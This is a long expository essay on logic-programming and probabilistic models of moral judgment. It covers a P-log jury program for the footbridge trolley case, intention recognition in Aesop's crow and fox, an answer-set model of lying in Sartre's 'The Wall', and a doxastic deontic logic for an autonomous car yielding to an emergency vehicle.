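Between 0.6 and 0.95, neither verdict is available, so the goal of judging the case has no solution. Han and colleagues take this to mean the jury needs more evidence.

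Each of the two clues may be true, false or unknown, which makes nine states of evidence. When a clue is unknown, P-log averages over both possibilities. For example, if the jury knows only that the bridge was not slippery, the probability of an intentional shove is 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.55, or 0.802.

| | Bridge slippery | Bridge not slippery | Bridge unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian running | 0.05, not guilty | 0.55, not guilty | 0.35, not guilty |
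| Ian not running | 0.45, not guilty | **0.97, guilty** | 0.762, no verdict |
| Running unknown | 0.29, not guilty | 0.802, no verdict | 0.597, not guilty |

Han and colleagues give four of these figures, and the rest follow from their program. They print 0.79 where the program gives 0.802, but both numbers lead to the same result.

Ian is guilty in only one of the nine states. With no evidence, the program acquits him, as a court should, but only narrowly, because it already puts the probability that he shoved the man on purpose at 0.597. If the programmer lowered the prior probability that he was running from 0.40 to 0.39, that figure would rise to 0.601 and the program would no longer acquit.

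In *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, Saptawijaya and Pereira present the same example as a form of argument in which new evidence can defeat an earlier judgment. If the jury first learns that the bridge was dry, the program returns no verdict. If a witness then establishes that Ian was walking, the program finds him guilty, but if he was running, the probability falls to 0.55 and the program acquits him.

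### What the program takes for granted

Line 1 gives the shove two possible values, intentional and accidental, but none for the case where Ian never touched the man. The program therefore cannot represent the possibility that the man jumped, slipped, or was pushed by somebody else. The death is not in the program either, so it cannot count as evidence for one explanation over another.

Even a small chance of another explanation would change the results. Suppose that with probability q Ian did not shove the man, whatever the state of the bridge. The highest probability of guilt the program could reach would then be 0.97 × (1 − q). This exceeds 0.95 only if q is below about 0.02, so if there were a 3% chance that the man jumped, the program could not convict Ian on any combination of the two clues.

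The program also treats each clue as either certain or unknown, but a witness's report is often only probably correct. A programmer could fix this by making the report a separate random attribute that depends on the real state of the bridge. Suppose Ian was certainly walking, and a witness who is right 90% of the time reports a dry bridge. The probability that the bridge was dry is then 0.54 / 0.58, or 0.93, and the probability of an intentional shove is 0.934. This is below the threshold, so the program returns no verdict. The witness would have to be right about 94% of the time for the program to return a guilty verdict.

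A different problem is that "intentional" has two senses, which Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) separate in *Presumed Innocent?*. Someone may act intentionally, meaning not by accident, or may have an intention, meaning a plan that aims at some goal. The jury program covers only the first sense, but Han and colleagues treat its result as an answer to whether Ian violated the principle of double effect, which depends on the second. In their revised Footbridge case, Ian shoves the man deliberately and hopes he will survive to throw the switch. The jury program would convict this Ian on the same evidence as an Ian who wanted the man dead on the track.

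### Convicting on a probability

The threshold of 0.95 implies a judgment about how bad different mistakes are. Let p be the probability that Ian is guilty, I the harm done by convicting an innocent man and G the harm done by acquitting a guilty one. Convicting does less expected harm than acquitting if

(1 − p) × I < p × G, that is, if p > I / (I + G).

For this limit to be 0.95, I must be 19 times G. Han and colleagues cite a legal article by J. O. Newman on quantifying proof beyond reasonable doubt, and Saptawijaya and Pereira describe 0.95 as common ground for the argument. Courts generally avoid giving juries a number, so a programmer who needs one has to justify the ratio of I to G that it implies.

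The lower threshold is harder to defend. Waiting makes sense while more evidence is coming. Once the evidence is complete, the same 19 to 1 ratio makes acquittal the better choice at every probability below 0.95, including in the two states where the program returns no verdict. Criminal courts likewise acquit a defendant when the prosecution fails to prove its case.

Some lawyers and philosophers object to convicting anyone on a probability alone, however high. Suppose a recording too blurred to show faces captures a hundred prisoners in a yard, ninety-nine of them attacking a guard while one stands aside. A prisoner picked at random took part with probability 0.99, but convicting him on that basis still seems wrong. The same reasoning would let a court convict all hundred, knowing that one of them was innocent.

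One reply is that all evidence leaves some chance of error. A court that relies on an eyewitness who is right 95% of the time will convict more innocent people than one that convicts prisoners picked at random from the yard. If the standard is meant to protect the innocent, it seems odd to accept the eyewitness testimony and reject the more reliable statistical evidence.

This reply shows that courts cannot avoid probabilities, but not that a high probability is enough. An eyewitness's report normally depends on what the prisoner did. If he had stood aside, the witness would probably have said so, whereas the figure of 0.99 would be the same either way.

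Ian's 0.97 is uncomfortably like the figure from the yard. The bridge would have been just as dry if he had bumped into the man by accident. Whether he was running or walking is a fact about him, but in the program it only makes an accident more or less likely. Neither clue is something he did because he wanted the man to die. It's hard to see how a jury could justifiably convict him on these two facts.

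A programmer could add the missing kind of evidence, which depends on what Ian had in mind. Suppose one in ten people who shove somebody on purpose have told a friend about the plan, compared with one in two hundred people who bump into somebody by accident. If Ian's friend testifies that Ian told him of such a plan, and the jury knows nothing about the bridge or Ian's pace, the probability rises from 0.597 to 0.967. These rates are invented, but the structure is better because the testimony depends on Ian's intention.

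### Reading a goal from an act

Pereira and Han (2009), in *Intention Recognition via Causal Bayes Networks plus Plan Generation*, infer an agent's intentions from both the circumstances that give rise to them and the acts that follow from them. They use a causal Bayesian network, whose arrows run from circumstances to intentions and from intentions to acts. After seeing an act, the observer uses the network to reason back to the intentions behind it.

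Their example comes from Aesop. A crow is holding a piece of cheese, and a fox praises her, hoping she will sing and drop it. The crow considers three goals the fox may have, in any combination: to get food, to please her and to take her territory. The fox is hungry with probability 0.5 and friendly with probability 0.01. An unfriendly fox wants food with probability 0.9 if he is hungry and 0.2 if he isn't. The network also has conditional probabilities for the other goals, and for the fox praising her given each combination of goals.

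Once the crow hears the praise, the computer multiplies the prior probability of each combination by the probability that that combination would lead to praise, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

| Fox wants | Before the praise | Probability of praise | Product | After the praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and to please | 0.012 | 0.95 | 0.012 | 0.033 |
| Food, not to please | 0.536 | 0.6 | 0.322 | 0.899 |
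| To please, not food | 0.026 | 0.8 | 0.021 | 0.057 |
| Neither | 0.426 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.011 |

The products add up to 0.358. Adding the first two rows of the last column gives a probability of 0.932 that the fox wants food, up from 0.549. The probability that he wants to please the crow also rises, from 0.038 to 0.090, because praise is good evidence of that too. It stays low because friendly foxes are rare in the network.

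The probability that the fox wants the crow's territory hardly changes, falling from 0.892 to 0.884. In the network, wanting territory affects the chance of praise only when the fox wants neither of the other things, so the praise is almost no evidence of whether he wants it. The probability is high because, under the network's assumptions, nine out of ten unfriendly foxes want the crow's territory, wherever she lives.

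Pereira and Han correct this with ordinary logic programming rules that adjust the network to the situation. The crow's territory is a tree, so a rule lowers the probability that an unfriendly fox wants it from 0.9 to 0.01. After the praise, the probability that the fox wants territory is 0.0099, and the probability that it wants food is 0.941. This is a good use of rules because an expert does not have to rebuild the network for each new case.

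### Checking goals against plans

The second stage uses a planner, a program that finds sequences of actions leading to a goal. For each goal that is still likely, the planner looks for plans that include the fox's observed actions. If it finds none, the crow can discard that goal.

In the published example, Pereira and Han run the planner on both food and territory, even though their update has just left food as the only likely goal. The planner finds a plan for each, so it rules out neither. To get food, the fox praises the crow, waits for her to sing, then grabs the cheese and eats it. To get the tree, he praises her, waits for her to sing, then approaches and attacks. Both plans begin with praise, so the praise doesn't show which one he is following.

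The plans are still useful because they show how the fox's behaviour would differ depending on what he wants. Pereira and Han suggest that the crow eat or hide the cheese, then start singing and watch the fox. If he comes closer, he wants the tree, and she can fly away. If he does nothing or leaves, he wanted the cheese. Unlike a jury, which can only wait for evidence, the crow can produce some, and she loses little by this test whatever the fox does.

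The test depends on the planner having listed all the reasonable plans. A fox who wanted the cheese might come closer to see where it had gone, and the crow would wrongly conclude that he was after the tree. The planner also works from the crow's knowledge of the world. If the fox is mistaken about something, his actions may fit no plan the crow would consider workable, and she may then discard his real goal.

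### Acting on a recognised intention

In Han and Pereira, in *Intention-based Decision Making via Intention Recognition and its Applications*, the recognised intention becomes a condition in the observer's own rules. Evolution Prospection gains a new statement, `has_intention(Agent, Goal)`, which the recognition system evaluates whenever a rule needs it. The statement can trigger a goal, favour one option over another or form part of an integrity constraint. With shorter names, the crow's program begins like this:

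```
on_observe(keep_cheese)  ←  has_intention(fox, food).
keep_cheese  ←  decline.
keep_cheese  ←  hide_cheese, sing.
keep_cheese  ←  eat_cheese, sing.
```

If the fox wants food, the crow acquires the goal of keeping her cheese and has three ways to do it. She has a prior preference for eating the cheese over hiding it, because somebody might steal it, and a posterior preference for singing, which she enjoys. She therefore eats the cheese and sings. If she looks a step further ahead and sees that her children will be hungry, she instead hides the cheese for them and sings.

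The weak point is that `has_intention` is true only for the most likely goal and ignores the others. In the network before the adjustment for the tree, food had a probability of 0.93 and territory 0.88, so a crow who relied on `has_intention` would protect her cheese and sing to a fox who very probably wanted her tree as well.

Han and Pereira also provide `has_intention(Agent, Goal, Pr)`, which returns the probability. An agent facing serious harm should use that version. Suppose the fox's plan to take the tree always works if she sings. Even after the adjustment, at a probability of 0.0099, singing is worth the risk only if losing the tree is less than about a hundred times as bad as missing the song.

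In another example, with much higher stakes, a general named David can either save a city of 5,000 people from an enemy attack or abandon it and keep his forces. He recognises that a third party intends to attack the same enemy the next day. His probability of winning the war is 0.9 if he keeps his forces and joins that attack, and 0.01 if he stays put. The program has him abandon the city.

The rule behind this choice compares only the probabilities of winning, and the system applies it before counting the people saved. David would therefore abandon the city even to raise his chances from 0.90 to 0.91. He also relies on the third party to attack, though the program requires only that attacking be its most likely intention. If the third party will attack with probability 0.4, wait with probability 0.35 and retreat with probability 0.25, the rule treats the attack as certain. Allowing for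 the uncertainty, David's chance of winning would be about 0.37, assuming he stays put if the third party does not attack. A general might be able to justify losing 5,000 people for that chance, but the program does not weigh one against the other.

### An intention threshold in the trolley cases

Han and Pereira return to the trolley cases with a small network that estimates the probability that an act is an intentional killing. The probability is 1 if the agent intends the harm as a means to a greater good. Otherwise, it is 0.6 if he has a personal reason to kill and 0 if he doesn't. An integrity constraint forbids the act if the probability is above 0.95.

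For the standard cases, the programmer manually enters the probability that the harm is an intended means, which is 0 in Bystander and 1 in Footbridge and Loop Track. These numbers serve the same purpose as the labels `ni_kill` and `i_kill` in the earlier programs, which had no equivalent of the personal reason. Suppose there is evidence, with probability 0.85, that Hank wants the man on the side track dead. The probability of an intentional killing is then 0.85 × 0.6, or 0.51. This is too low for the constraint to apply, so Hank may still throw the switch, but Han and Pereira say it is high enough to call for further investigation.

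With these numbers, an investigation into Hank's motive could not change the verdict. Even if it proved that he wanted the man dead, the probability that he intended to kill him would be 0.6, still far below 0.95. Seeing him throw the switch wouldn't change the probability either, because the network gives that act a probability of 1 whether or not he intends to kill.

The printed programs also contain a naming error. One rule derives `intentional_kill`, but the constraint tests for `intentional_killing`. The computer treats these as unrelated names, so the constraint would never apply and Ian would shove the man to save the five. Using one name for both restores the intended result.

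### When the other agent expects to be read

In the crow's network, a fox who wants only food has a 0.6 chance of praising her. That number describes foxes who flatter crows because flattery works. Once crows treat praise as a sign of hunger, hungry foxes have less reason to praise them.

Suppose they mostly stop, and the 0.6 falls to 0.05 while everything else in the network stays the same. The probability that a fox who praises the crow wants to please her then rises from 0.09 to 0.51, and the probability that he wants food falls to 0.61. Crows who learned these figures would have more reason to trust praise, so flattery would start to work again. A fixed table therefore can't stay accurate for long if the foxes can work out what is in it.

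Han and Pereira recognise that agents hide their real intentions and fake others when deceit benefits them. A deceiver can choose acts that fit an innocent plan just as well as the real one, in the way that the fox's praise fits both of his hostile plans. The observer can't tell such plans apart by calculating more carefully from the same act. She needs to set a test or wait until the plans call for different acts, and a fox who suspects a test may behave well until it is over.

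Noise causes a milder problem. If an innocent agent sometimes does odd things by mistake, the tables can give each odd act a small probability. If that probability were zero, one mistake would permanently rule out the agent's real goal.

### Recognition in populations

Han and Pereira have also studied intention recognition in populations, where agents change their behaviour in response to one another. They report that their work with Francisco Santos showed that intention recognition can promote cooperation among self-interested agents. Studies of this kind use games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Simulated players meet repeatedly, and strategies that earn more become more common.

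A simple game shows why recognition can help. Each player may pay 1 to give the other player 3. Defectors never pay. Recognisers pay only if they judge that the other player is a recogniser too, and they judge correctly with probability a. The average payoffs per meeting are as follows:

| | Against a recogniser | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser earns | 2a | −(1 − a) |
| Defector earns | 3(1 − a) | 0 |

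The value of recognition depends on how common it already is. If half the population are recognisers with accuracy a, they earn more than defectors when 2a − (1 − a) > 3(1 − a), so a must be above 2/3. If only one player in ten is a recogniser, a must be above about 0.86, because most of a recogniser's meetings are with defectors who may fool them.

In a population evenly divided between recognisers and defectors, recognisers with an accuracy of 0.8 earn 0.7 per meeting and defectors earn 0.3, so recognition spreads. But recognisers also misjudge one cooperative partner in five and refuse to help them. This lowers their payoff only slightly in the game, but the same error rate would be unacceptable in a jury.

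A result about populations gives little support to any single verdict. It may show that a rough ability to read intentions helps agents on average, given certain payoffs and a particular mix of strategies. An agent deciding whether Ian is a murderer needs to know how often it is wrong about people like Ian, and how bad that mistake would be. The game's payoffs also do not measure whether refusing to help was fair.

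### A model of how people infer intentions

People also judge intentions without seeing them, and a program meant to reproduce their moral judgments has to model how they do it. In Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, the observer assumes that the agent chose the best available plan for its own aims. The model uses an influence diagram, which is a causal network with extra nodes for the agent's decisions and for how much it values each outcome. It finds the intention in three steps:

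1. Find the plan that gives the agent the highest expected utility.
2. Take the best outcome that the agent can foresee from that plan.
3. Find the smallest set of events in that outcome whose removal from the diagram would change which plan is best. The agent intends those events, and the others are side effects.

In Bystander, the agent would throw the switch whether or not the diagram included the man on the side track, so hitting him is a side effect. In Loop Track, the agent would have no reason to throw the switch without the collision, so it intends the collision. The plan would work just as well if the trolley hit the man without killing him, so the model classifies his death as unintended.

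This is close to QUALM's counterfactual test, which removes the harm and checks whether the agent would still reach the goal, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues check whether the agent would still choose the plan. Their version can also remove several events together without the programmer grouping them in advance, which solves the problem of the two heavy men. The shove becomes pointless only when both collisions are removed. By the printed definition, the two collisions together form one of these smallest sets, so Ian intends both.

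The model also covers whole plans. In one new case, a trolley is heading for one person. The agent can divert it onto a side track with five people on it, then use a second switch to send it onto an empty track before it reaches them. Taken alone, the first step endangers five people to save one. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect people to find that step permissible as long as the agent intends to throw the second switch.

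### From inferred intention to permissibility

An observer doesn't usually know what the agent values. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore have the computer draw many possible agents at random, some of whom want to kill and some of whom value their relatives more than strangers. It works out what each would do and keeps only those who would have acted as the real agent did. The proportion of these who intended harm gives the probability of a harmful intention, H. If D is the number of lives saved minus the number lost, two formulas predict the probability that somebody will call the act permissible:

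from intention: 1 / (1 + exp(−7 × (0.3 − H)))

from lives: 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × D)).

The full model takes a weighted average of two formulas, one for intention and one for lives. The intention formula gives 0.89 when harm is certainly unintended and 0.007 when it is certainly intended. The formula for lives gives 0.77 when an action saves five people and one person dies.

Their own experiment varied where people stood on the tracks, how many there were and whether any of them was the agent's brother. Participants rated it highly impermissible to divert a trolley from one stranger towards two, and inferred that the agent intended to kill the two. When the one person was the agent's brother, they rated the same act permissible and inferred that the agent was following a norm of caring more about loved ones. Inferred intention can explain the difference between the ratings, but the formula for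 lives can't, because it gives 0.43 in both cases, since one more person dies than is saved.

The same reasoning can count against the agent. Suppose her brother is on the side track, two strangers are on the main track, and she diverts the trolley towards him. She may value all lives equally, or she may want him dead. Say that 2% of people in her position would want that, and that 90% of the rest would spare a brother at the expense of two strangers. Of those who divert the trolley, 17% then want the brother dead. If 99% of the rest would spare him, the figure is 67%. The intention formula gives a permissibility of 0.71 in the first case and 0.07 in the second, although she has done exactly the same thing. (These percentages are invented for the example and leave out the model's random variation.)

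The model fits the older trolley data less well. If being hit counts as harm, a weight of 0.27 on the intention formula produces 0.80 for Bystander and 0.56 for Loop Track. These values are quite close to the survey by Hauser and colleagues, in which 89% and 56% of participants accepted the act. But the same formulas also produce 0.56 for Footbridge, because the agent again intends the collision and the numbers of deaths are the same. Only 11% of participants accepted the shove. If only death counts as harm, the model treats the man's death as unintended in all three cases and predicts no difference between them. Something other than intention and the number of lives must be affecting people's answers, such as the physical contact.

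### A presumption of good intentions

Observers also need a starting assumption about what people usually want. Levine and colleagues point out that when somebody diverts a trolley, the facts alone fit an intention to save five people, to kill one, or to do both. They propose that people have a "good intention prior", which means that if an act has both good and bad effects, people presume the agent intended only the good ones unless there is evidence against this. Levine and colleagues describe their experiments with adults and preschool children as the first empirical support for this idea.

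Default negation suits a presumption of this kind:

```
intends(Agent, Good)  ←  causes(Agent, Good), good(Good), not rebutted(Agent).
```

The program's default is that the agent intends the good effect, unless the program can derive a rebuttal, such as a threat or a clear benefit to the agent from the victim's death. A probability could express the same presumption, but the probability of harmful intent would have to be much lower than the jury program's 0.597.

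The presumption is probably correct for most people, and it means an innocent agent does not have to prove what he intended. It also helps Hank if he hates the man on the side track, because his act looks the same as anyone else's as long as there are five people to save and nobody knows about the hatred.

### When the intention matters

Better inference cannot settle whether Hank's hatred should affect the verdict at all, because that is an ethical question. Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *The Potential of Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality*, draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who separates two uses of moral principles. One is to decide whether an act is permissible, by asking whether anything justifies an exception to the general rule. The other is to assess how well the agent decided. On this view, throwing the switch is permissible because it saves five people,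 although Hank's reason deserves criticism if he does it to kill an enemy.

If Scanlon is right, the personal reason in Han and Pereira's network belongs in a judgment of Hank, not in the constraint on throwing the switch. The same problem arises if a programmer uses the intention formula of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues to decide what an agent may do. The formula may still accurately describe what people say, since people may well conflate whether an act is permissible with how to judge the person who does it.

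Scanlon accepts that intention sometimes affects permissibility. An act may be wrong because it is part of a larger wrongful course of action, and intentions also matter in failed attempts, discrimination and threats. The trolley case with two switches fits the first exception. Diverting the trolley towards five people is permissible only as part of a plan to divert it again, so an observer who sees the first switch move has to judge what the agent will do next.

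The victim's state of mind can also matter. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, concentrate on the wrongdoer's intentions, beliefs and desires, but note that moral evaluation also depends on factors such as the other person's consent. If the man on the bridge had wanted to save the five and had asked Ian to push him, Ian's plan would be the same and the shove would still be intentional. Most people would presumably judge it differently, but the jury program would return the same verdict because it has no rule about what the man wanted.

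## Verdicts when the agent's beliefs may be false

The jury and the crow both attached probabilities to what they didn't know. An agent can instead treat some statements as true and others as false, and leave the rest open. Some of its beliefs may be mistaken, so an act that is right given what it believes may be wrong given the facts.

### Judging by beliefs or by facts

Suppose someone takes a sweet from a baby and throws it away for fun, not knowing that it contains poison. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* uses a case like this to explain Derek Parfit's distinction between senses of "wrong". An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. Taking the sweet is wrong only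 in the belief-relative sense, since it saves the baby's life. Parfit adds an evidence-relative sense, which depends on what the agent has decisive reason to believe. Someone who reads a poison warning on the sweet, fails to see the danger and lets the baby eat it acts wrongly in the evidence-relative sense, though not in the belief-relative sense.

A fact-relative verdict often doesn't help an agent choose. In *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) discuss a puzzle by the philosopher John Horty in which somebody hides a coin and an agent may bet on which side is up. A correct bet pays €10, while a wrong bet or no bet pays nothing. One of the two bets is sure to win, so the agent knows that, by the facts, it ought to win, but it doesn't know which bet would do so. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen therefore give their logic separate operators for what an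 agent objectively ought to do and what it subjectively ought to do.

According to Dorsey's *Objective Morality, Subjective Morality and the Explanatory Question*, the objective standard still determines whether an act in fact conforms to what morality requires.

### Pablo's beliefs and the facts

*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) applies both standards in an answer set program based on "The Wall", a short story by Jean-Paul Sartre. During the Spanish Civil War, Falangists (Spanish fascists) question a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Pablo thinks Ramon has gone to his family's house, but Ramon is in the cemetery. In a simplified version of the plot, Pablo first says that Ramon is in Madrid. When the Falangists press him, he says that Ramon is in the cemetery. They find Ramon there and kill him.

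Pablo's second answer is true, but he doesn't believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) uses the same story to explain that this is still a lie on the traditional definition, which requires only that the speaker believe the statement to be false. The program classifies "Madrid" as an objective lie (dishonest and false) and "cemetery" as an erroneous lie (dishonest but true). If Pablo named the house, that would be an erroneous truth, because he would be honest but mistaken.

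A belief base is the set of statements an agent takes to be true. The program has one for Pablo and another for the real situation:

| Statement | Pablo's belief base | True base |
|---|---|---|
| Where Ramon is | family's house | cemetery |
| The Falangists are hostile to Ramon and to Pablo | yes | yes |
| The Falangists are murderers | yes | yes |
| They would find "family's house" credible | yes | yes |
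| They would find "cemetery" credible | yes | yes |
| They would find "Madrid" credible | yes | no |

Pablo therefore makes two mistakes, one about Ramon and one about his questioners. With shorter names, these are the main rules for how the Falangists react:

```
1.  search(L)    ←  say(L), credible(L).
2.  kill_ramon   ←  search(L), ramon_at(L).
3.  escaped      ←  evade, search(madrid).
4.  harm_pablo   ←  search(L), not ramon_at(L), not escaped.
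```

The Falangists search any place they find credible and kill Ramon if he is there. If he isn't there, they harm Pablo for lying, unless Pablo escaped while they were in Madrid. They can also harm Pablo for refusing to answer, for saying something they don't believe, or for a failed escape. Killing has a utility of −4 and harm −3.

The computer applies the same rules to both belief bases. The totals below follow from the rules and utilities, assuming that silence and an unbelievable answer each lead to one harm.

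| Pablo's decision | What he expects | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Name the house | Ramon dies (−4) | Pablo suffers harm (−3) |
| Name the cemetery | Pablo suffers harm (−3) | Ramon dies (−4) |
| Name Madrid and stay | Pablo suffers harm (−3) | Pablo suffers harm (−3) |
| Name Madrid and escape | nobody suffers (0) | the escape fails (−3 or worse) |
| Stay silent | Pablo suffers harm (−3) | Pablo suffers harm (−3) |

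### The verdicts on the two lies

Sartre's story resembles a dispute from the 1790s. Benjamin Constant argued that a murderer who asks where his victim is has no right to the truth. Kant replied in *On a Supposed Right to Lie* (1797) that lying is wrong even then. Icard and colleagues write both positions as rules and add two forms of consequentialism.

- Deontologism, based on Kant, forbids lying and enabling a killing, without exception.
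- Principialism, based on Constant, has the same two duties but allows some lies. One version allows lying to somebody who doesn't deserve the truth. The other allows it if Pablo expects honesty to have worse consequences.
- Expected consequentialism requires the decision with the highest utility according to Pablo's belief base. Each decision has only one outcome in that base, so the calculation involves no probabilities.
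- Actual consequentialism uses the true base instead.

An earlier version of the model, which Icard, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), in *Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, presented in slides, gives different verdicts on the same story:

| Theory | 2025: Madrid | 2025: cemetery | 2026: Madrid | 2026: cemetery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontologism | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Principialism, undeserved truth | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
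| Principialism, worse consequences | permitted | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Expected consequentialism | permitted | forbidden | permitted, with escape | forbidden |
| Actual consequentialism | forbidden | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |

Part of the difference comes from whose information the program uses. In 2025, expected consequentialism forbade the cemetery lie because Ramon dies, even though Pablo doesn't expect him to. The 2026 program forbids the same lie because Pablo expects the Falangists to discover it and harm him, while in Madrid's case he expects to get away. Using Pablo's expectations seems the better way to apply a belief-relative standard. In one table, the 2026 paper evaluates each statement by itself, without silence or escape as alternatives, and there expected consequentialism permits both lies. The verdict therefore depends as much on the choice of alternatives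 as on the choice of belief base.

The version of principialism that compares consequences permits the cemetery lie by only one point, because Pablo expects a utility of −3 from lying and −4 from honesty. If the programmer had given harm a utility of −4 as well, this version would forbid the lie.

Naming the house ties for best, at −3, when judged by its actual consequences. Pablo would therefore be permitted to tell the Falangists where he believes his comrade Ramon is hiding, because he happens to be wrong. That may be the correct fact-relative verdict, but it would be a poor reason to excuse Pablo if he had meant to betray Ramon.

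Under deontologism, every answer Pablo could give is forbidden. Both lies break the rule against lying, and he expects that naming the house would enable a killing. Silence breaks neither rule, so the printed rules permit it. *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) points out that Constant's original case rules out silence, because the murderer threatens to kill the householder too unless he answers yes or no. In the program, silence has bad consequences but is still possible, which makes Kant's position look easier to accept than it would be in Constant's case.

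Kant also argued that a liar is responsible for unforeseen results. In his example, a householder tells a murderer that the victim isn't at home, but the victim has slipped out unnoticed and meets the murderer in the street. Kant blames the householder for the death. Pablo's second lie closely resembles this case, but the 2026 program forbids it under deontologism only because it is dishonest, so it would forbid a harmless lie just as firmly. The 2025 slides also count the killing against Pablo, which is nearer to Kant's argument but holds him to facts he could not have known.

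### Changing one fact

Icard and colleagues test the program with two variants that do not change its rules. The first adds one fact to the true base, that the Falangists would find "Madrid" credible. They now go to Madrid, and Pablo can escape.

This variant can't change the verdict of expected consequentialism, although the paper presents it as separating the two lies under that principle. Expected utility depends on Pablo's belief base, which already contained the fact, and naming Madrid and escaping was already the best plan by his beliefs. The change affects actual consequentialism, under which this plan rises to 0 and becomes the only one permitted. Naming the house and staying silent, which had tied for best, are now forbidden. Both forms of consequentialism now choose the same plan, although Pablo is still wrong about where Ramon is, because that error doesn't affect which plan is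 best.

In the second variant, a good friend asks the question instead of the Falangists. The friend is not a murderer by nature but has a private motive to kill Ramon, so the programmer removes the fact that the questioner is a murderer and keeps the rule that leads to the killing. Pablo says that Ramon is in the cemetery. The two versions of principialism now disagree. One forbids the lie because the friend still deserves the truth, while the other permits it because honesty would be worse.

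This disagreement depends on a questionable encoding choice. Icard and colleagues describe Constant's exception as covering murderous intent, and the friend intends to kill Ramon, but the program tests whether the questioner has the character of a murderer. If it tested for intent, both versions would permit the lie. The program also gives the friend the Falangists' other reactions, so he harms Pablo for keeping quiet, which is odd for a good friend.

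### What the program cannot leave open

The program treats any statement missing from a belief base as false, so Pablo can't be unsure. If he has no idea where Ramon is and his belief base contains no location, he reasons as if he were certain that Ramon is nowhere. Any place he names then counts as a lie. The program also predicts that the Falangists will find nobody wherever they search, so Pablo expects no risk to Ramon from naming a place at random.

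The verdicts are also wrong when Pablo has no belief about where Ramon is. The version of principialism that considers consequences compares those of the lie with those of naming the place where Pablo believes Ramon is. If there is no such place, the exception never applies and every answer is forbidden. Icard and colleagues acknowledge the underlying limit, which is that their model can't represent someone who makes a statement while believing neither it nor its opposite.

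Philosophers face a similar problem when they judge an act relative to limited information. The Philosophers' Magazine asks what it could mean to say that someone ought to do something "given only" that she made a promise. Whether the promise binds her depends on whether she made it freely, and in any real situation she either did or didn't. A logic program gives a definite answer because it assumes there was no duress if the belief base doesn't mention any. This makes the verdict computable, but the program treats a fact the programmer forgot the same way as a fact the agent has ruled out.

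The rules for the Falangists' reactions also allow no uncertainty. They are the same for both belief bases, and everyone in the model is assumed to know them. If the Falangists search the right place, they always kill Ramon. Kant imagines that neighbours might catch the murderer while he searches the house, but these rules can't represent that possibility. The Falangists also don't learn to distrust prisoners who lie. The program can't yet handle a plan that fails halfway, such as when Pablo waits for the Falangists to leave for Madrid but they don't believe him. Icard and colleagues leave such revisions to future work.

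A programmer could represent an agent's ignorance as a set of possible situations. Suppose Pablo knows that Ramon is at the house or in the cemetery but not which, and knows that nobody will believe "Madrid". Naming either place leads to −4 if he is right and −3 if he is wrong. Silence leads to −3 in both situations, so it is never worse than naming a place, and Pablo can choose it without assigning probabilities. The choice is harder when each act would be better in a different situation.

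### The car and the cyclist

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) treat a case like this in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*. "Doxastic" means concerned with belief, and "deontic" means concerned with duty. They developed their logic, which is not a logic program, partly because they found that no one had combined logic-programming approaches to norms with a logic of belief.

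An agent in this logic has a set of situations that it considers possible. The agent believes a statement if it is true in all of these situations, and considers the statement possible if it is true in at least one. If a statement is true in some and false in others, the agent believes neither the statement nor its negation.

In their example, an emergency vehicle is approaching an autonomous car from behind. The car should move right to let it pass, but there may be a cyclist on that side. A programmer could forbid the move under either of two conditions:

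| The car's belief | Forbidden if it believes a cyclist is present | Forbidden if it can't rule out a cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| A cyclist is present | forbidden | forbidden |
| Open | not forbidden | forbidden |
| No cyclist is present | not forbidden | not forbidden |

The two norms differ only when the question is open, which is when the car most needs guidance. Pablo's program could not express the difference because it has no middle row for that case.

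The car can also be wrong about the norms. If moving right is forbidden when a cyclist can't be ruled out, the prohibition applies whether or not the car knows about it. But the car concludes that it must not move right only if it also believes the norm exists.

### The cost of the worst case

Suppose first that the norms refer to facts. The car must move right if an emergency vehicle is approaching, and must not move right if a cyclist is there. Breaking the first norm carries a penalty of 1, and breaking the second carries a penalty of 2. The car correctly believes that the emergency vehicle is coming but has no belief about a cyclist. Engesser and Ciabattoni find each choice's highest penalty across the situations the agent considers possible, then pick the choice with the lowest maximum.

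| Choice | No cyclist | Cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't move right | 1 | 1 | **1** |

The car should not move right, given what it believes. If there is a cyclist, that is also the best choice given the facts. If there is no cyclist, the best choice is actually to move right, and the car blocks an emergency vehicle unnecessarily.

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two standards always agree if the problem is "local" and "truthful" and every available decision is consistent with the facts and norms. In a local problem, each norm's condition refers only to the agent's own beliefs. The agent must also have a settled belief about whether each norm exists, and about anything the norm requires or forbids other than the agent's own decisions. A problem is truthful if the agent has no false beliefs about matters outside its control.

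The proof relies on agents knowing their own beliefs, which the logic assumes. An agent can therefore always tell whether the condition of a local norm holds. A given decision then has the same cost in every situation the agent considers possible, so there is no worst case to search for. If the agent's beliefs are also true, that cost matches the real one.

To make the car's problem local, they rewrite its norms:

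- Move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is coming and you don't consider a cyclist possible.
- Don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist.

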